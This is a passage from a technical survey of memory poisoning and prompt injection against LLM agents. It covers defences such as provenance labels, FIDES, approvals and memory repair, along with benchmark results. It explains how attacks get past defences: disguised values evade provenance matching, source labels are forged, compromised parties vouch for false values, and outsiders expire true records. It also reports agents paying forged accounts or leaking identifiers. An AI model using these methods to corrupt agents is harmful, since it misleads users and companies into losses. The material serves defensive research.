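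TMA-NM's result of zero also follows directly from its rule, provided the labels are correct. The models affected only how often the agent attempted the attacker's action. The 68% is therefore the result for a defence that works as its rule describes, not a measured failure rate for SuperLocalMemory, CaMeL or FIDES.

Some of the other tests rely less on reconstructions of competing methods. In one, a real language model scored each stored item from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the threshold score at which the software blocked an action. The lowest threshold blocked every laundered attack but also every legitimate action. The lowest threshold that allowed every legitimate action also allowed 25.9% of the attacks.

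TMA-NM also blocked four published attacks that were reproduced for the benchmark. One of them, Trojan Hippo, which plants an instruction to send private data to the attacker, succeeded 78% of the time with no defence and 44% with a language model as judge. On Mem0, a memory framework that rewrites what it stores, TMA-NM reduced attack success from 50% to zero, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through with or without it. In a longer test where the agent could look things up over several turns, TMA-NM reduced attack success from 61.7% to zero.

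All of these results depend on the system labeling each channel correctly and on the software identifying which stored item a value came from. One supporting study identified the item by matching text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade such matching by disguising the value. The model might also assemble an account number from fragments in several notes.

The perfect score for legitimate actions applies only to cases that the benchmark supplied with two trusted sources. Nobody has measured how often a real company has two such sources for a routine action. Removing step 3 lowered the agent's usefulness from 96% to 77% and let no attacks through, so an agent needs some way to act on outside information once trusted parties have confirmed it.

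The eight models are no longer current, but newer ones are also vulnerable to poisoning. With no defence, attack scores on *MemForm* averaged 35.2 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 58.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Warning the model instead

A simpler method would be to tell the model that an item is untrusted and let it decide. The Arcade.dev figures for this method come from Argha's conference talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, which reports a fall from 88.8% to 33.3% in one class of contamination. In the abstract, Argha acknowledges that some classes of attack remain, but doesn't name the models, define the contamination or give the number of trials. AAIF calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary", and the company would have to agree if a third of forged account numbers still led to a payment.

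*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested warnings in more detail. An agent had to grant or refuse access requests from an employee whose stored record falsely described her as an administrator. With no warning, five models wrongly granted 72% of the requests, which was every request the record would have justified if it were true. Tagging the record "unverified" reduced this to 28–52%, depending on the model.

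A stronger instruction not to trust the record stopped the wrongful grants, but only because the models referred every request to a person, even when the record was correct. The three models tested when they could also consult a reliable staff directory made no wrong decisions, even with a plainly worded record that carried no warning. This suggests that showing the purchasing agent the registry record next to the web note would help more than putting a stern label on the note alone.

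Source labels inside the text are also easy to forge. When the false claim about Alice cited a "system of record", all five models granted access as often as when it was stated confidently with no source. Asking a model to infer the source from the text worked no better in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, where a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through.

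A small pilot by Alpay and Alpay compared labels with enforcement more directly, using one small model and synthetic cases. With source labels alone, the model gave 45 correct answers out of 64, but only 32 once the researchers repeated contradictory summaries. When software kept inadmissible records away from the model, the repetition made no difference.

A warning makes a bad payment less likely, but a check in code can prevent it if the memories are labeled correctly. Warnings are still useful for ordinary answers, which have no payee field for software to check.

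### Labels within one session: CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES apply a similar check while an agent works on a single task. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the choice of actions from the data those actions use, and attaches permissions that limit how tools may use the data.

FIDES, from Microsoft, hides untrusted material from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns a web page, the software stores the text under a name such as "page 1" and shows the planner only that name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, and the software fills in the text, still labeled as untrusted, when that tool is called. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body.

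The planner sometimes needs to know what the hidden text contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a second model, with no access to tools, that reads the text and answers in a fixed format. For the purchasing agent, the question could be whether the supplier's page lists a different account number from the registry. A yes or no cannot contain an account number, but it is enough to prompt a call to the supplier. A deceptive page could still make the answer wrong.

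With the policy checks on, no prompt injection succeeded in the FIDES tests. With them off, 152 succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. The checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed in most settings:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
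| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing the names of hidden items. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file made the later payment untrusted. Paying a supplier's invoice is a similar task.

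The main difference from TMA-NM is what happens after the session ends. Louck assumes that systems like FIDES treat everything retrieved from memory as clean, but the formal model behind FIDES also labels the data that tools write to storage. If a developer saved those labels with each memory item, the note about account B would still be untrusted when the agent retrieved it weeks later. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) labels everything the agent's software can show the model, including stored facts, skills and summaries. Each label names a channel, a person and a device, because one messaging app can carry messages from both trusted and untrusted contacts.

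### Approvals and compromised parties

Some checks ask the user for approval, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warns of this fatigue and of attackers who exploit it, but neither PPMF nor TMA-NM has been tested for it with real users. The number of requests depends partly on how many independent parties the company requires to support a value. In TMA-NM, a value from untrusted memory passes automatically only if at least $k$ parties support it, so raising $k$ from two to three sends every value with exactly two supporting parties to the user.

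The company can make fewer requests by asking only when a supplier's details change. PPMF's design also allows confirmations with an expiry date or a maximum amount, although its tests used simple yes-or-no confirmations. An approval might cover payments of up to 20,000 euros to account B for three months. The clerk would be interrupted less often, but the company could lose several payments through one mistaken approval.

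Requiring more parties gives better protection against compromised tools. Louck had trusted parties vouch for the attacker's value in tests with three models:

| Compromised parties | Required | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67% |
| Two in the same domain, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two in the same domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0% |

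The software therefore has to know which services depend on one another, which can be hard to determine. Louck recommends two parties for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments or permission changes, and new user approval for the most serious actions. These thresholds don't help if the agent reads the account directly from a compromised registry.

### Answers that mislead people

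An action check cannot stop a false memory from influencing what the agent tells people. Suppose an employee asks for the supplier's bank details and the agent replies "account B", leaving out the registry record. If the employee then enters that account on the bank's website, the software has no agent action to check. Louck excludes such answers from TMA-NM's guarantee and relies on showing the source with the answer.

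A misleading answer can also defeat the approval step. If the agent later asks the same employee to approve a payment to account B, the employee may agree because they remember the earlier answer. Their approval is genuine, so the token is valid. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* excludes cases where an attacker deceives a real user into confirming.

The approval request should therefore come from the payment software and show facts that the agent did not select: "Pay 18,400 euros to account B? The registry lists account A. Account B comes from a web page." When a supplier's bank details change, the company can send this request to someone in accounts who has not seen the agent's answer, and require them to call the supplier before approving.

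## Withdrawing trust from a stored memory

Suppose the clerk phones the supplier and learns that account B has never belonged to the supplier. The agent's note from the web page has already gone into the weekly summary of five items. The agent used that summary to write a plan, "On the first of each month, pay the supplier's invoices into account B", and has already drafted next month's payment. Correcting only the note would leave account B in the summary, the plan and the draft payment.

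To withdraw trust from a stored memory, the system has to stop the agent from retrieving it, find everything the agent derived from it, and undo its effect on the scores and links of other items.

### Finding the item behind a failure

Here the phone call identified the false item. A company that notices only a missing payment has to work backwards, and it may blame the model instead of the memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in *The Misattribution Gap*, using three agents that write reports from a shared store. An attacker uploads one document, written like a compliance policy, that requires reports to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibit. The store doesn't record where documents come from, so in later sessions the agents receive this one as trusted company policy. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited the document as an authority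 in its reasoning before complying.

The researchers then applied three existing methods for diagnosing agent failures to 64 cases that such documents had caused. One method attributed all 64 to the model, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third returned "ambiguous" every time. A company that accepted the first method's diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the document in the store, so the violations would return.

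Ahad and colleagues also prove that session logs alone cannot separate a poisoned agent from one with a faulty model. An investigator who can change the memory can learn more by running their counterfactual test. The test first repeats the task to confirm that the failure recurs. It then removes one stored entry at a time, starting with the most frequently retrieved, and runs the task again after each removal. It treats the first entry whose removal ends the failure as the cause. The failure recurred in 24 of 25 attack scenarios, and the test identified the right entry in 21 of those 24 (87.5%). It flagged no entry in 14 harmless scenarios.

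In the three misses, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the researchers removed the document, apparently because of clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store. The paper treats this as specific to one model, but the test could miss in the same way whenever an agent's earlier outputs preserve the effect of a removed entry.

Removing one entry at a time also fails when any one of several entries is enough to cause the action. If five records in the store name account B, the agent may still pay into account B after the test removes any one of them. Testing every combination of $n$ entries could take $2^n$ runs, so removing all the records that name account B at once would be more practical.

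### Stopping retrieval

Many memory systems keep facts that have become invalid for the record and mark them as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark changes what an agent does. They loaded five memory systems with an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a newer one that prohibited it, then had nine models choose an action in each of nine scenarios.

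Graphiti returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same when the researchers switched off its filter for expired records. Agents using these two systems took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The revoked policies tended to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was out of date. When a filter kept revoked records out of the search results, no agent took the harmful action.

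The paper's statement that no system enforces revocation by default is a little too broad. With default settings, Mem0 withheld a record marked as revoked, and cognee and langmem deleted the old policy. But these three systems failed at the earlier step of recording a revocation when the researchers described the policy change in plain text. They recorded none in the nine scenarios, while Graphiti recorded four and Zep six. Zep doesn't show the revocation mark to applications, so they cannot filter by it.

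Even a filter that successfully removes a revoked memory can miss records the agent wrote after acting on it. In a further test on Graphiti, agents that had acted on the revoked policy stored their decision as a new record. The filter removed the policy but not the decision, and new agents took the harmful action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs on the next three tasks. When the decisions went through Graphiti's ordinary extraction, only 6.1% remained as active records, and new agents took the harmful action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

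The supplier's payment plan is a record of this kind. Asking a second agent to review it may not help if that agent reads the same store. Without the filter, reviewing agents chose the harmful action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had chosen it.

### Copies that outlast the original

Yang and colleagues measured how poison spreads in MemoryDojo, their benchmark of multi-session tasks. Each run is a series of ordinary office, travel, banking or Slack tasks, one per session. The researchers add an attacker's instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and don't interfere again. The memory system supplies stored items before each session and saves a record of it afterwards. That record leaves out the retrieved items, so the system doesn't copy old memories directly into new ones.

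With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 30.1% to 71.0% when another model had refined the attack's wording for each system. Each of these runs used only one kind of task. When runs mixed all four kinds and started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory, the refined attack still worked in four of the five systems, but on no more than 5.3% of later tasks.

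The benchmark distinguishes persistence, in which the agent retrieves an entry from the original write, from propagation, in which it retrieves an entry that a later session created or rewrote. The table shows how often each kind appeared, as a percentage of the later sessions that retrieved any poison.

| Memory system | Original only | New entries only | Both | New entries, alone or with the original, after refinement |
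|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3 | 8.0 | 31.7 | 62.8 |
| Graphiti | 81.9 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 37.3 |
| Letta | 77.3 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 53.5 |
| Mem0 | 78.1 | 0.9 | 21.0 | 46.1 |
| Memora | 62.4 | 6.6 | 31.1 | 52.3 |

Deleting only the original just before one of these sessions would have left the new entries available to retrieve. This applies to 18% to 40% of the sessions with the plain attack and 37% to 63% with the refined one. These figures only roughly indicate what deletion would achieve, because Yang and colleagues didn't test it. Deleting the original early would have prevented some of the new entries, and after a late deletion the agent might have retrieved copies that had ranked just below it.

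*MemPoison* (2026) reports that deleting the planted item and rerunning retrieval made more than 90% of the poisoned answers clean at the benchmark's levels L1 to L3. Deleting the original probably works best before the agent has done much with it.

### Repairing the summary and the plan

If the system has saved the parent links of every item, it can follow them from the note to the summary, the plan and the draft payment. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a repair procedure that withdraws all of these before it rebuilds any of them. For the supplier, it would work like this:

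1. The system makes the note, summary, plan and draft unavailable to the agent.
2. The model writes a new summary from the four surviving items, which include the registry record of account A.
3. The model writes a new plan from the new summary.
4. The system checks both and returns each to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

The order matters because the agent might otherwise follow the old plan while the model is still rewriting the summary. Rebuilding the summary also keeps the delivery address and payment date. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) recommends rebuilding conversation summaries because deleting a whole summary over one message loses everything else in it.

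Rebuilding costs model calls, so the system may not want to rebuild everything. Zhao and colleagues give each item $i$ a value $w_i$ and a cost $c_i$, and choose the set that maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i,\qquad x_i\le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the system rebuilds the item and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, the summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and the plan has a value of 3 and a cost of 2. The summary alone scores −0.2 and isn't worth rebuilding. But the plan scores 2.4 and needs the summary, so the system rebuilds both for a total of 2.2.

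In tests on two benchmarks, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available after a source had changed. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the parent links are complete. Removing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected items available, and removing 5% left 61.8%, because one missing link can hide every item beyond it.

Many items cannot be rebuilt. On the tool-use benchmark, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the candidates for repair after a correction but only 22.4% after a deletion. On the other benchmark, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. It therefore helps if the clerk also confirms that account A is still right, because the model then has a correct account to put in the new plan.

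The final check has to be thorough, because checking only the format passed 88.6% of outdated items and testing only on sample tasks passed 29.8%. For the supplier's plan, the software should confirm that account B is gone and that the payment takes its account number from the registry.

The draft payment needs different treatment because it has effects outside the memory. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs each derived item according to its type. It revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries for rebuilding. For reversible tool actions, it only logs an obligation to cancel them. It logs other actions as irreversible, so a payment already sent to account B would appear in the log, but someone would still have to ask the bank to return the money.

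MemTX relies on the agent to declare where each new item came from. In one family of tests, agents copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source, and every method failed every case with all five models. These failures are a good reason for the software around the model to record what the model has read.

Searching the text for "account B" is a poor substitute for missing links, because the plan might say "use the same account as for the March invoice", which leads to account B without naming it. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether facts could still be recovered from related evidence after a deletion and cleanup. Facts that depended on a chain of relations were the most recoverable in 12 of 16 configurations. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says any claim of recovery should specify which derived items the operator repaired and tested, and which the operator still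 cannot reach.

If a website turns out to be compromised, the repair has to start from every item that came from it. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a store that contained 30 poisoned entries. Methods were scored on removing the poison, keeping good memories and preventing the poison from coming back. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that examined the content scored 0.036. Removal by source dealt with four of the five kinds of poison, but not with false content mixed into a legitimate memory.

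Repairing a poisoned memory store often damages harmless memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of repairs removed the poison, but only 62.5% preserved the harmless memories, and 56.1% did both.

### Recomputing scores and links

A false item can change the scores of items that weren't derived from it. In BeliefMem, for example, a single web page about account B could lower the score of account A from 0.99 to 0.25. Withdrawing the page doesn't restore the old score, which can't be recovered from 0.25 alone.

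Some scores are easy to reverse. If a system multiplied the odds of account B by 3 because of one report, it can divide them by 3 again, and a credence of 43% returns to 20%. Dividing doesn't work if the system limits the total weight of evidence from each origin. When fifty copies from one site together count as one report, removing one copy should leave the score unchanged. It is safer to keep the evidence in a log and recompute each affected score from what remains.

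The company should also remove the links that came from the web page. It should then recompute mention counts, community summaries and the weight of any link that grew stronger because the agent retrieved the note with other items. If the agent uses A-MemGuard, its store of lessons may list account A as a past mistake. If it does, the company should delete that lesson too.

### How an attacker can expire a true fact

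When a filter hides revoked records, it matters who can revoke them. Fei and colleagues found that Graphiti usually expires one speaker's fact after a single contradicting turn from another speaker, and doesn't record whose turn caused this. After such a turn, an agent that searched only valid facts got 64% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, compared with 5% after an unrelated turn.

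Checking who had written each fact didn't help, because the facts that reached the agent were all genuine. A-MemGuard prevented none of the wrong answers.

The setting that made agents safe in Shen and colleagues' experiments therefore made them vulnerable here. In the purchasing case, a web page stating that the supplier has closed account A could cause the registry record to expire. A strict filter would then hide it, and the agent might find only account B.

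The own-records rule prevents this by ignoring any expiry that an outsider caused, so the memory has to record who caused each expiry. MemTX instead compares the authority of the two sources. A new claim replaces the old one if its source has more authority and is rejected if its source has less, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.

Either rule would also ignore a genuine notice that account A has closed. The system should save the notice as a conflict, so that someone calls the supplier before the next payment. An administrator must also be able to revoke any record, because a thief who used a clerk's login to enter a false account will not withdraw it.

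Resolving conflicts by date can go wrong even without an attacker. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting records. An early version treated the order of the search results as a sign of age. On one system without dates, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records if it can't determine which is older.

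### Quarantine, deletion or a lower level

The company can lower an item's trust level, quarantine the item or delete it. An item with a lower trust level remains available to the agent but counts for less. Lowering the level suits other claims from the same website, such as its delivery times, which the phone call put in doubt but didn't disprove. It isn't enough for the note about account B, because the agent could still retrieve the note and repeat it to an employee.

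A system that lowers its trust in a memory also needs a way to restore it. The method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) weakens suspect memories and later restores those that seem harmless. Without the restoring step, accuracy on a medical-records agent was 67.4%, compared with 85.0% at the best setting. On a second agent, it was 38.0% instead of 61.2%.

Deletion is the right choice for passwords and private data, but deleting every copy is difficult. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that deleted text can survive in unused database pages, search indexes and backups. One version of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table. Deletion can also destroy the evidence of how the false claim got in, along with the parent links the company needs to find the summary and the plan.

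Quarantine keeps an item and its links but excludes it from ordinary searches. Kumiho, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, keeps every old version for audit and returns it only on explicit request. Quarantine is fully effective only if the filter covers every search by every agent that uses the store. A disproved item should stay in quarantine until a person releases it, however long it goes without a complaint.

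Quarantine is the best of the three options for the note about account B, because the web page may still be online and the agent may read it again. If the system has kept the note and the page's hash, it can recognise an unchanged page and attach the clerk's finding to the new note before the agent uses it. A reworded page would have a different hash, but the system could still compare its account number with the one in quarantine.
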